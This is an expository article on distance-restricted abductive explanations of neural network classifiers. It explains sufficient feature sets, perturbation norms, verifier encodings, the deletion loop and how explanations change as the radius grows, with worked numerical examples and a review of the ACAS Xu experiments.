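# Abductive explanations of neural network decisions that hold within a perturbation ball

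## What does an abductive explanation promise, and what changes inside a ball?

An abductive explanation of a single decision by a machine learning model is a set of input features, such as pixels of an image or columns of a table, that are enough to keep the model's output the same if their values are held fixed. The other features may take any values in the original definition, but in a newer form, the distance-restricted explanation, they may vary only within a chosen distance of the input.

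Both forms carry a guarantee that better-known tools for explaining models lack. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the outputs for inputs sampled near the one in question, and Anchors looks for features that keep the output the same with high probability, so neither can rule out an exception. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022), which describes a system for explaining image models, gives a medical example where an exception would matter. Suppose a tool reports that a diagnosis model relied only on a patient's skin lesions, but patients with similar lesions and a different skin tone receive different diagnoses. The explanation is wrong and hides a bias.

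### Sufficient sets and explanations

Let κ be a classifier, that is, a function that assigns a class to every possible input. The input has m features. Each feature has a domain, the set of values it can take, and the feature space F contains every combination of those values. Take a particular input v, which the classifier puts in class c. A set of features X is sufficient for this decision if

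> for all x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X, then κ(x) = c.

The features in X are fixed and all others are free. X is sufficient if the decision stays the same for every combination of values of the free features, including combinations that never occur in practice. A sufficient set always exists, because fixing the whole input leaves no feature that can change. An explanation must therefore also contain no feature that could be dropped without losing sufficiency.

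Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, illustrate this with a small model of university admissions. An applicant has four yes-or-no features: work experience, a first-time application, a pass in the entrance exam and good grades. The model admits an applicant who has all four. Work experience and good grades are sufficient for that decision, since the model admits every applicant who has both, regardless of the exam result or any earlier application. The decision has two other explanations. One is work experience, a first-time application and a pass in the exam. The other has good grades in place of work experience.

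All three sets are minimal because if you remove any feature from a set, some applicant who matches the rest is rejected. Only the first, with two features, is also minimum, meaning no sufficient set is smaller. If features are assigned different penalties, the minimum explanation is the one with the lowest total penalty.

The difference between a minimal and a minimum explanation matters mostly for computation. A method can find a minimal explanation by starting from the whole input and going through the features once, freeing each in turn and fixing it again if the decision could then change. The order of the features affects which explanation it finds and how large that explanation is. Finding a minimum explanation requires a search over many candidate sets. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, put the worst case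 at an exponential number of checks, compared with one check per feature for a minimal explanation. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that finding a minimum explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for neural networks in general, which places the task above the NP-complete problems in the standard ranking of difficulty. Most methods for neural networks therefore compute a minimal explanation instead.

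In logic, abduction means reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it. Ignatiev and colleagues treat the model as the background theory, the input's feature values as the available hypotheses, and the prediction as the observation. An explanation is then a subset of the feature values that, together with the model, entails the prediction. The same sets can also be defined through prime implicants, which are conditions that imply a formula but no longer imply it if any part is removed. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) treats the two views as equivalent and prefers abduction because it extends more easily to models that are not Boolean.

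### One more condition

The distance-restricted version adds a single clause to the definition. With a radius ε greater than zero and a norm lₚ to measure distance, X is sufficient within the ball if

> for all x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X, and ‖x − v‖ₚ ≤ ε, then κ(x) = c.

*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses this form. The definitions of minimal and minimum stay the same. The new clause is in the "if" part of the statement, so the prediction no longer has to stay the same at points outside the ball. A set of features that is sufficient without the restriction is therefore sufficient inside every ball around v, but a set that is sufficient inside a ball may fail just outside it.

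Restricting the inputs to a ball also means that an explanation can be empty. If every point in the ball gets the same class, the input is ε-robust, and the empty set is sufficient. Without a ball, this can happen only when the classifier gives every possible input the same class. Wu and colleagues don't consider an empty set a valid explanation and advise using a larger ε.

Requiring an unchanged class makes little sense for models that output a number, since almost any change to the input changes the output slightly. Wu and colleagues allow the output to change by at most δ, a second parameter, which they set to zero for classification.

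What a given radius permits depends on the norm. Four are in common use:

- The l₁ norm adds up the absolute changes in all features.
- The l₂ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The l∞ norm is the largest change in any single feature.
- The l₀ norm counts the features that change at all, by however much.

Under l₁ and l₂, the further one free feature moves, the less room is left for the others. Under l∞, each free feature can take any value from vᵢ − ε to vᵢ + ε, regardless of the others. Fixed features add nothing to the distance under any of these norms, so measuring it over the whole input gives the same result as measuring it over only the free features, as VeriX does. Work on text requires a further choice because a network represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations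 for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) draw a separate region around each word and let all the free words move within their own regions at once.

### A worked example

Huang and Marques-Silva use a classifier small enough to check by hand. It has three features, each of which can be any real number, and two classes:

> κ(x) = 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃; otherwise κ(x) = 0.

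The input is v = (1, 1, 1). Here x₁ lies between 0 and 2, and 4 is at least 2, so the class is 1.

Without a restriction on distance, the only explanation is {1, 2, 3}, the entire input, because freeing any one feature allows the class to change. If x₁ is free, setting it to 0 changes the class. If only x₂ is free, setting it to 4 makes x₂ + x₃ equal to 5, which exceeds 4x₁ = 4, so the class changes. The same is true for x₃.

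Now suppose the ball has radius 1 in the l₁ norm and only x₁ is fixed. The other two features can move by a total of at most 1, so their sum can rise from 2 to at most 3. That is still below 4, and x₁ has not moved, so the class remains 1 throughout the region and the set {1} is sufficient. Any set that leaves x₁ free allows the point (0, 1, 1), which lies at distance 1 and has class 0. The set {1} is therefore minimal, and it is the only explanation.

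A change of norm alters the arithmetic even when the radius stays at 1:

| Norm, radius 1 | Largest x₂ + x₃ with x₁ fixed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| l₁ | 3 | {1} |
| l₂ | 2 + √2, about 3.41 | {1} |
| l∞ | 4 | {1} |
| l₀ | no upper limit | {1, 2, 3} |

The l∞ case only just holds, because the two sides of the inequality are equal (4 ≥ 4). Under l₀, a radius of 1 lets one free feature take any value, and changing one free feature is enough to change the class.

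The example also shows that unrestricted explanations are the distance-restricted explanations for the l₀ norm at radius m, where m is the number of features. An input cannot differ from v in more than m features, so this ball contains the entire feature space and every point satisfies the distance clause. Huang and Marques-Silva remark on this equivalence, and *Distance-Restricted Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which develops the general theory, repeats it.

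An l∞ ball can do the same when every feature has a bounded domain. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, a ball of radius 1 around any image contains every possible image. VeriX includes this setting, ε = 100%, as the largest in a series of radii. No finite l∞ radius is large enough for the three-feature classifier, because its features range over all real numbers. An unrestricted explanation is in this sense a special case of a restricted one, where the ball contains every possible input.

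### The verifier

With four yes-or-no features, we can list all sixteen applicants. For a neural network with continuous inputs, even a tiny ball contains infinitely many points, so testing them one at a time can never establish that a set of features is sufficient. This requires a verifier, a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a property of the output, and checks whether the property holds throughout the region. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) defines a verifier by its three possible results. It proves that the class stays the same, returns a counterexample (an input in the region with a different class), or ends without a conclusion.

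The quality of the explanation depends on whether the verifier is sound and complete. A sound verifier reports "holds" only when the property holds, and a complete verifier always reports "holds" when the property holds, given enough time. Unsoundness is the more serious problem because the method might then free a feature that can change the decision, which would make the guarantee false. If the verifier is sound but incomplete, the guarantee still holds. However, as Wu and colleagues point out, the method keeps a feature fixed whenever the verifier cannot settle its case, so the explanation may include unnecessary features and therefore not be minimal.

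Sound but incomplete verifiers are common because they are fast. They often replace the exact network with a simpler, looser approximation. If the property holds for the approximation, it also holds for the network, but the approximation can fail even when the network satisfies the property. *FAME* (2026), a method for large networks, describes this as sound but conservative verification. Even verifiers that are complete in principle run under time limits, and De Palma and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume completeness for large networks.

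Huang and Marques-Silva use "sound" and "complete" the other way round from VeriX, because they apply the terms to a search for adversarial examples, which are inputs within the ball that get a different class. They call a tool sound if every adversarial example it reports is real, and complete if it finds one whenever one exists. Their completeness protects the guarantee, so it corresponds to soundness in VeriX.

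### Where the restriction came from

Researchers have used abduction to produce explanations since at least the late 1980s, but have only recently applied it to machine learning models. In 2018, Shih and colleagues defined their explanations for Bayesian network classifiers, which compute the probability of a class from the observed features. They translated each classifier into a decision diagram, a graph that gives the same answers, and read the explanations off the graph. Ignatiev and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks in a 2019 conference paper. They wrote the network as a set of linear constraints with some whole-number variables and used a standard solver to check sufficiency.

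Their experiments used networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, far smaller than anything in practical use, and the explanations were long. For networks that told one handwritten digit from another, a minimal explanation contained on average about 64% of the image's 784 pixels. For some inputs in the tabular datasets, the solver could not drop any feature from the explanation. The authors thought the reductions reasonable, but Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, called size arguably the most visible drawback of such explanations. They proposed requiring only that the decision hold with high probability, rather than with certainty.

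In 2021, La Malfa and colleagues introduced a bound on the changes an explanation must withstand, for networks that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Without a bound, the explanation would usually be the whole text, because it is hard, and often impossible, to guarantee an output against every possible change in a continuous space with many dimensions. Even with a bound of ε = 0.1, the smallest explanation of one ten-word film review was the entire review. They preferred regions built from each word's nearest neighbors to plain balls.

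VeriX extended the bounded version to images in 2022. Wu and colleagues objected to unlimited changes on grounds of realism as well as size, because a guarantee that covers every possible input also covers many that no camera would produce.

Huang and Marques-Silva adopted the restriction in 2023 mainly to explain larger networks. Existing methods could handle networks with a few tens of ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Research on adversarial examples had produced much faster verifiers, which already worked within a ball. Adding the distance clause to the definition allowed these tools to compute explanations directly. The test networks, built for aircraft collision avoidance, had 300 ReLUs, more than ten times the earlier limit, but only five input features. Marques-Silva later described the approach as giving up global validity for a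 local definition that existing tools can handle.

Izza and colleagues credit the 2023 paper with the first discussion of how the two kinds of explanation relate, which is right for the general definition with an arbitrary norm. La Malfa and colleagues had already made much the same observation for a particular case. They showed that adding the bounds on the free words to the logical formula turns the abductive kind of explanation into theirs.

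### One idea under many names

The terminology is not settled. According to *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023), *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) introduced the term "sufficient reason" for what Shih and colleagues had called a PI-explanation, short for prime-implicant explanation. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, confirm that both terms correspond to abductive explanations, and they match their own "necessary reasons" to contrastive explanations, the minimal sets of features that allow the output to change when they are free to vary. From about 2021, papers introduced separate names for abductive explanations restricted to a ball, and some newer papers, including *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), make the ball part of the basic definition.

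| Source | Name | Free features may take | Sets that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shih and colleagues | PI-explanation | any value | minimal |
| *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* | sufficient reason | any value | minimal |
| Ignatiev and colleagues | abductive explanation | any value | minimal or minimum, as specified |
| La Malfa and colleagues | optimal robust explanation | values in a bounded region | minimum cost |
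| Wu and colleagues | optimal robust explanation | values in the ball | minimal |
| Huang and Marques-Silva | ε-AXp | values in the ball | minimal |
| Izza and colleagues | dAXp | values in the ball | minimal |
| De Palma and colleagues | robust explanation, a kind of verified explanation | values in the ball | any sufficient set; "optimal" if minimal |
| *Explaining, Fast and Slow*; Refaeli and colleagues | sufficient explanation | values in the ball | any sufficient set |

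AXp abbreviates "abductive explanation", and a "weak" AXp is a sufficient set that need not be minimal. Several of the names are easy to confuse. An "optimal robust explanation" has the lowest possible cost in the 2021 work on text, while in VeriX it is only minimal, and a smaller one may exist. A "sufficient reason" is always minimal, but a "sufficient explanation" can be the whole input. The term "abductive explanation" no longer identifies which inputs a guarantee covers, since *FAME* uses it for guarantees over a region that is often a ball. To know what a paper's explanations guarantee, one has to check the set of inputs over which the output must hold.

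## What is the verifier asked in each case?

To find out whether a set of features X is sufficient, a verifier searches for an exception. Izza and colleagues derive the search by negating the definition twice: X is sufficient exactly when no input agrees with v on X, stays within the other limits and gets a different class. For an unrestricted explanation, the verifier therefore looks for an input x that meets three conditions:

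> xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X;
> xᵢ is in its domain for every other feature i;
> κ(x) ≠ c.

For a distance-restricted explanation, x must meet one more:

> ‖x − v‖ₚ ≤ ε.

If some x meets all the conditions, the query is satisfiable and x is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it. If no x does, the query is unsatisfiable, which proves that X is sufficient.

The two queries differ by one condition, but that condition can greatly change how long a verifier takes because of how verifiers represent a network.

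### The network as a set of constraints

A solver can only search for x if the network is encoded as constraints. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) treats the network and the feature domains as fixed background. The values in the explanation, this background and the negated prediction must be jointly unsatisfiable.

Each layer of a ReLU network computes weighted sums, which can be written as linear equations. The ReLU is harder to encode because its output equals its input when the input is positive and is 0 otherwise. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates a standard solution on a network with one unit, whose input is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. The encoding writes this sum as t − s, where neither t nor s may be negative, and adds a yes-or-no variable that forces one of them to be zero, so the unit's output is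 t. Constraints of this kind form a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which everything is linear but some variables must be whole numbers.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use a version that depends on knowing limits for the unit's input. If z always lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is equivalent to

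> y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

When a is 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0. When a is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. The limits must be finite, so this encoding does not work if the free features range over all real numbers.

The main alternative is a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. Ignatiev and colleagues also tried their encoding of unrestricted queries on SMT solvers. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains why neural networks are hard for such solvers. Without the activation functions, a network is a list of linear conditions that must all hold, which linear programming handles easily. Every ReLU adds an "or" between two cases, so the number of combinations grows exponentially. *Reluplex* (2017), an SMT solver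 designed for neural networks, treats the ReLU as a basic type of constraint, so it can delay splitting a unit into its two cases and often avoid the split.

### What the ball adds

Under the l∞ norm, the restriction barely changes the encoding. Each free feature already has an interval of permitted values, its domain, and the ball only narrows that interval. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, a free pixel with value vᵢ may now range from vᵢ − ε to vᵢ + ε, cut off at 0 and 1. Fixed features get the single value vᵢ. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) encodes the query this way in VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX.

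The other norms limit the free features jointly, so a separate interval for each feature is not enough. For l₁, the encoding needs a new variable dᵢ for each free feature, with the linear constraints dᵢ ≥ xᵢ − vᵢ and dᵢ ≥ vᵢ − xᵢ, and the sum of the dᵢ must be at most ε, which is also a linear constraint. For l₂, the sum of the squares (xᵢ − vᵢ)² must be at most ε², a quadratic constraint that a purely linear solver cannot handle. Tjeng and colleagues note that l₁, l₂ and l∞ require no additional integer variables. The l₀ norm would require them, because it counts how many features change.

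### Narrow intervals and undecided units

The restriction saves time mainly through the limits l and u. If a unit's input can never be positive, the unit is always off and outputs 0. If its input can never be negative, the unit is always on and passes the input through unchanged. In both cases the unit is linear over the whole region, so the variable a is unnecessary. Only units whose input could be either negative or positive still need it.

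Verifiers usually obtain the limits by propagating bounds through the network. The simplest method, which *Verified SHAP* (2026) calls interval bound propagation, starts with the interval of each input feature and computes lower and upper limits on the value of every unit, layer by layer. Narrower input intervals give narrower limits, and the limits are exact when every interval is a single point.

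A network with two inputs between 0 and 1 is enough to show the effect:

> h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.8)
> h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 0.3)
> class 1 if h₁ − 2h₂ > 0; otherwise class 0.

At v = (0.6, 0.6), the inputs to the two units are 0.4 and −0.3, so h₁ = 0.4 and h₂ = 0. The score h₁ − 2h₂ is therefore 0.4, and the class is 1. The table lists the queries with at least one free feature, first over the whole domain and then in an l∞ ball of radius 0.1. It omits the query with both features free over the whole domain, because a counterexample with one free feature is also a counterexample to that query.

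| Free | Interval | Input to h₁ | Input to h₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 0 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.8 | −0.9 to 0.1 | counterexample at x₂ = 0 |
| x₁ | 0 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.8 | −0.7 to 0.3 | counterexample at x₁ = 0 |
| x₂ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 | −0.4 to −0.2 | class 1 throughout |
| x₁ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 | −0.4 to −0.2 | class 1 throughout |
| both | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.6 | −0.5 to −0.1 | class 1 throughout |

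When either feature is free over the whole domain, both units are undecided. Setting x₂ to 0 turns both units off and gives a score of 0, which is not positive, so the class changes. Setting x₁ to 0 gives a score of −0.6, which also changes the class. Neither feature can be free, so the unrestricted explanation is {1, 2}.

Inside the ball, h₁ is always on and h₂ is always off, even with both features free. The score is then x₁ + x₂ − 0.8, which is never below 0.2. Arithmetic is enough to prove that the class holds, without splitting into cases. The input is therefore ε-robust, and its distance-restricted explanation is empty.

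Verification becomes harder again with a slightly larger ball. With both features free and ε = 0.18, each input runs from 0.42 to 0.78. The first unit is still always on, with an output of at least 0.04, but the input to the second can now be as high as 0.06. Interval arithmetic combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂ and gives a lower bound of 0.04 − 2 × 0.06 = −0.08 for the score, which neither proves nor refutes that the decision holds. The bound is loose because h₁ is lowest when both inputs are 0.42, while h₂ is highest when x₁ is 0.42 and x₂ is 0.78.

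Splitting the second unit, h₂, into its off and on cases resolves the query. If h₂ is off, the score equals h₁ and is at least 0.04. If h₂ is on, the score simplifies to 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.2, which is at least 3 × 0.42 − 0.78 − 0.2 = 0.28. The class stays the same in both cases, and therefore throughout the ball.

Complete verifiers do the same on a larger scale, using branch and bound. According to De Palma and colleagues, the verifier first looks for a counterexample, then computes a lower bound on the gap between the scores of the current class and its closest rival. If the bound is positive, the class cannot change in that part of the search. Otherwise the verifier picks an undecided ReLU, splits the problem into one case where it is on and one where it is off, and repeats the procedure for both. With k undecided units, there may be up to 2ᵏ combinations to examine. Better bounds reduce the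 number of splits. According to Refaeli and colleagues, the state-of-the-art verifier α,β-CROWN belongs to a family that propagates provable bounds on every neuron. Such tools can use linear functions of the inputs as bounds instead of plain intervals, which preserves some of the relationships between units that interval arithmetic loses.

Tjeng and colleagues measured how much the narrow intervals matter. They used a network with 4,804 ReLUs that recognizes handwritten digits and let every pixel change by up to 0.1. On average only about 121 ReLUs were undecided, and once the bounds were available the solver needed 0.08 seconds per image. When they instead computed the bounds over the whole domain and added the ball only afterwards, the question and its answer stayed the same, but the average solving time rose to 56.47 seconds and the number of steps in the search tree went from about 2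 to about 650.

This comparison isolates the effect of the bounds, since the region was the same both times. An unrestricted query has wide bounds and a larger region to search, though its fixed features shrink both. The larger region doesn't make the query harder when it contains an obvious counterexample. The slow queries are those where the class holds and the verifier has to rule out every combination.

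The same experiments suggest that the total number of ReLUs is a poor measure of difficulty:

| Network | ReLUs | Undecided at ε = 0.1 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, robust training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Same design, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional, robust training | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| One hidden layer, a different robust training | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

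The network with 500 ReLUs took almost seven times as long as the one with 48,064. Tjeng and colleagues found that the time depended less on the total number of ReLUs than on how many were undecided and how many classes the bounds could not rule out.

### One query for each rival class

With more than two classes, κ(x) ≠ c is true if the network predicts any class other than c. Many verifiers can check only one of these classes at a time. To show that no allowed perturbation of an image of a "2" is classified as another digit, such a verifier may need nine queries, one for each other digit, and all nine must be unsatisfiable. A counterexample for any one digit is enough to end the check.

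In VeriX+, Wu and colleagues therefore test the rivals in order of their scores on the original input, starting with the most likely. On a convolutional network for traffic signs, this alone reduced the average time per explanation from 1,898 to 1,313 seconds. On a smaller network for digits, it reduced the time only from 92 to 81 seconds.

Results from the original VeriX also show that checking rival classes can slow down an explanation. Wu and colleagues compared a digit classifier with a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. The taxiway network had larger images (1,458 pixels against 784), and a single check took longer (0.020 seconds against 0.013). But a full explanation took less time (115 seconds against 161) because the network outputs a number, so there are no other classes to check.

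One query can also cover all the rivals. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* does this in a MILP by adding one yes-or-no variable per rival. Tjeng and colleagues use a similar encoding but first discard every class whose highest possible score is below another class's lowest. In their small, robustly trained convolutional network, this removed six or seven of the ten classes on average. Narrow intervals help here too, because they keep the classes' possible scores further apart.

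The encoding also needs a rule for ties. VeriX+ checks whether another class can score strictly higher, so a tie does not count as a change in the prediction. The two-input network gives class 0 a score of 0. If the network assigned ties to class 1 instead of class 0, x₂ = 0 would no longer be a counterexample, and {1} would be the unrestricted explanation.

### From single queries to a minimal explanation

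Each query tests one candidate set. The deletion loop produces a minimal explanation in a single pass through the features, and it works the same way for both kinds of explanation. At each step, it frees one feature and fixes it again if the verifier returns a counterexample.

The fixed features form a sufficient set after every turn of the loop. This is true at the start, when the whole input is fixed. Later, a feature stays free only if the verifier has proved that the remaining fixed features are sufficient. The final set is therefore sufficient.

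The final set is also minimal. When the loop tried to free any feature i that remains in the set, the verifier found a counterexample that matched v on all the other features fixed at that time. The loop could only free more features after that, so the counterexample also matches v on every feature in the final set except i. The final set is therefore not sufficient without i. The argument also holds for distance-restricted queries, because the counterexample lies in the ball and the ball does not depend on which features are fixed. Huang and Marques-Silva base their version of the proof on monotonicity, the property that fixing more features can never make a sufficient set insufficient.

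On the two-input network without a ball, the loop frees x₁, gets a counterexample and fixes x₁ again. The same happens with x₂, so the result is {1, 2}. With ε = 0.1, the loop frees x₁ and then x₂ without getting a counterexample, and ends with the empty set.

Each of the loop's m checks may involve several rivals. The checks tend to become harder as the loop proceeds, because each freed feature enlarges the region that the next proof must cover. Consecutive queries are very similar, so De Palma and colleagues reuse case splits from earlier queries. VeriX orders the features by a measure of sensitivity.

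QuickXplain and binary search test groups of features, so one unsatisfiable query can free many features. This saves queries when most features are unnecessary, but in the worst case the VeriX+ version of QuickXplain needs 2(m − 1) checks, almost twice as many as the loop.

### Using an existing robustness tool

A tool for testing robustness normally lets every feature vary within the ball. To compute explanations, it must also let the user fix individual features with constraints of the form xᵢ = vᵢ. If the tool accepts a separate interval for each input, the user can fix a feature by giving it an interval of zero width. Apart from this, Huang and Marques-Silva require only that the tool be sound and complete, as they define those terms.

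None of these requirements is specific to ReLU networks, so the same loop can explain any model that has a suitable robustness tool. The loop needs no changes to benefit from improvements in these tools.

A tool for l∞ balls can in principle also answer unrestricted queries on bounded domains, but without the benefit of narrow bounds.

### The worst case

Restricting the check to a perturbation ball does not move the problem into an easier complexity class. For piecewise-linear networks, which include all ReLU networks, Wu and colleagues note that a single check is NP-complete. Every known method takes exponential time on the hardest cases. VeriX runs one check per feature, so the exponential part of its running time comes entirely from the verifier.

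Restricting the query to a small ball cannot remove this difficulty. If the free features in a hard query range from 0 to 1, we can divide the first layer's weights for these features by 2ε and adjust its biases to match. The new network then takes the same values inside a ball of radius ε as the old one did over the whole domain, so the new query is just as hard, however small ε is. In practice the restriction helps because trained networks are rarely this steep, and many of their units keep the same state throughout a small ball.

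### The collision-avoidance experiment

Huang and Marques-Silva tested the loop on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. *Reluplex* had already used a prototype of this system as its case study. Each network has five output classes and six hidden layers, with 300 ReLUs in total. The researchers picked three random inputs per network and computed an explanation for each at ε = 0.05 and another at ε = 0.1. They used Marabou, an SMT-based verifier. Each explanation took five calls, one per feature, with a limit of 4,800 seconds per call.

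The individual results add up as follows:

| | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per explanation | 27 s | 494 s |
| Longest time | 17,220 s | 16,505 s |
| Explanations with a timeout | 6 of 135 | 29 of 135 |
| Empty explanations | 63 of 135 | 30 of 135 |

Doubling the radius made the median time about 18 times as long. A larger ball can contain more counterexamples, and its wider intervals tend to leave more units undecided.

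For 18 of the 135 inputs, however, the smaller radius took longer. Huang and Marques-Silva explain that the time also depends on how many features the loop frees. For one input, the explanation at ε = 0.1 kept four features and took 46 seconds. At ε = 0.05 it kept one and took 1,111 seconds, because the later queries had to cover changes to several features at once. Another input needed all five features at ε = 0.1, and the loop finished in 1.8 seconds.

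A few results are doubtful. One input has an empty explanation at ε = 0.1 but a two-feature explanation at ε = 0.05. Both can't be correct, because an input that is robust in the larger ball is also robust in the smaller one. Four others show a timeout although the total time is below the limit for a single call. These entries are too few to explain the difference in results between the two radii.

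Huang and Marques-Silva compare the 300 ReLUs in the networks they tested with the roughly 20 that earlier methods for unrestricted explanations could handle. The comparison fairly describes what users could compute before and after, but it does not show how much of the gain comes from restricting explanations to the ball. The verifier and the networks also changed, and the number of features fell from 784, the pixels of a digit image, to five. They did not run unrestricted queries on the ACAS Xu networks.

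That last difference matters a lot because each feature needs at least one check, and free features make the checks harder. For classifiers with many inputs, De Palma and colleagues put the practical limit for minimal distance-restricted explanations much lower, at networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. Methods for larger image networks still find sufficient sets, but they don't prove that every feature in a set is necessary.

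## How do the explanations change as the radius grows?

A larger ball contains all the inputs of a smaller ball around the same point. As ε grows, the class must stay the same for more inputs, so fewer sets of features can guarantee it. The explanations are the minimal sets that still can, and they change less predictably. Enlarging the ball can remove some explanations and add others, and the deletion loop may even return fewer features.

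### Sufficient sets can only become fewer

If a set of features S is sufficient at radius η, it is also sufficient at any smaller radius ε. Any input that matches v on S and lies within ε of v also lies within η of v, so it gets the same class. Izza and colleagues state this for every norm. They also state, again for every norm, that if freeing some features allows the class to change at ε, freeing them also allows it at η, because the counterexample is still in the larger ball.

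The size of a minimum explanation never falls as ε grows. The smallest sufficient set at a larger radius η is also sufficient at ε, so the smallest one at ε has at most as many features. If features have different penalties, the lowest total penalty of a sufficient set also never falls as ε grows.

At a given radius, the l₁ ball lies inside the l₂ ball, which lies inside the l∞ ball, so a set of features that is sufficient under l∞ is also sufficient under l₁ and l₂.

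An unrestricted explanation stays sufficient at every radius, but it may not be minimal. For the three-feature classifier of Huang and Marques-Silva, the unrestricted explanation {1, 2, 3} shrinks to {1} within an l₁ ball of radius 1. Every unrestricted explanation contains a distance-restricted one, which the deletion loop can find if it starts from the unrestricted explanation instead of the whole input.

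### One classifier at every radius

The same classifier assigns class 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and the input is (1, 1, 1). In the worst case within an l∞ ball of radius ε, a free x₁ is at 1 − ε and a free x₂ or x₃ is at 1 + ε. The class holds as long as 4x₁ − x₂ − x₃ ≥ 0 at that point. The condition 0 < x₁ < 2 never fails first, because x₁ would have to move by 1.

| Fixed features | Lowest value of 4x₁ − x₂ − x₃ | Sufficient up to |
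|---|---|---|
| none | 2 − 6ε | ε = 1/3 |
| {2} or {3} | 2 − 5ε | ε = 2/5 |
| {2, 3} | 2 − 4ε | ε = 1/2 |
| {1} | 2 − 2ε | ε = 1 |
| {1, 2} or {1, 3} | 2 − ε | ε = 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 2 | every radius |

Comparing these limits shows which sufficient sets are minimal at each radius:

| Radius | Explanations | Minimum size | Number of sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1/3 | the empty set | 0 | 8 |
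| above 1/3, up to 2/5 | {1}, {2}, {3} | 1 | 7 |
| above 2/5, up to 1/2 | {1}, {2, 3} | 1 | 5 |
| above 1/2, up to 1 | {1} | 1 | 4 |
| above 1, up to 2 | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | 2 | 3 |
| above 2 | {1, 2, 3} | 3 | 1 |

In the last two columns, the minimum size never falls and the number of sufficient sets never rises, as the proofs require. The number of explanations, however, rises from one to three, falls back to one, rises to two and ends at one.

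### Minimal sets appear and disappear

In their 2023 report, Huang and Marques-Silva remarked that the number of explanations never decreases as the radius grows, and that every explanation at one radius is part of some explanation at any larger radius. Their own classifier is a counterexample to both statements under l∞. It has two explanations at ε = 0.45, {1} and {2, 3}, but only {1} remains at ε = 0.8, and {2, 3} is not part of {1}.

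Both of them also co-wrote the 2024 paper by Izza and colleagues, which makes the claim only for sets that need not be minimal. That paper still wrongly describes the number of sufficient sets as non-decreasing. The accompanying proposition implies that this number can only fall or stay the same as the radius grows, while the number of sets that allow the class to change when freed can only rise or stay the same. The two numbers always add up to 2ᵐ, where m is the number of features, because a set is sufficient exactly when freeing all the other features cannot change the class.

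The 2024 paper also gives examples of minimal sets that do not persist. In one, the input is (1, 1, 1), and only four inputs get a different class: (0.5, 0.5, 1), (1, 0.5, 0.5), (−0.5, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −0.5). Under the l₁ norm, the first two are at distance 1 and the others at distance 1.5. With ε = 1, fixing either feature 2 or both features 1 and 3 excludes the two nearer inputs, so the explanations are {2} and {1, 3}. With ε = 1.5, the ball also contains the other two inputs, which leave feature 2 unchanged, so {2} is no longer sufficient. The only explanation is then {1, 3}.

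Each set is an explanation over at most one unbroken range of radii. As ε grows, a set can lose sufficiency but never gain it. An explanation therefore stays minimal for as long as it stays sufficient, because none of its proper subsets can become sufficient. Once it stops being sufficient, it cannot be an explanation at any larger radius. The range for {1} runs from just above 1/3 to 1, and the range for {2, 3} from just above 2/5 to 1/2.

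However, a feature can disappear from the explanations and return as the radius grows. Features 2 and 3 belong to an explanation at ε = 0.45 and to none at 0.8, but each belongs to one at 1.5. A feature missing from every explanation at one radius may therefore still matter at a smaller or larger one.

### A larger radius can give a smaller output

As the radius grows, the size of the smallest explanation never falls, but the explanation that the deletion loop returns can get smaller. This is because the loop only guarantees that no feature can be removed from its explanation, and a smaller explanation may exist. Suppose the loop tries to free the features of the three-feature classifier in the order 1, 2, 3.

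At ε = 0.45, the loop can free feature 1 because {2, 3} is sufficient up to 0.5. Freeing feature 2 as well would leave {3}, which is sufficient only up to 0.4, so the loop fixes feature 2 again. The same happens with feature 3, and the loop returns {2, 3}.

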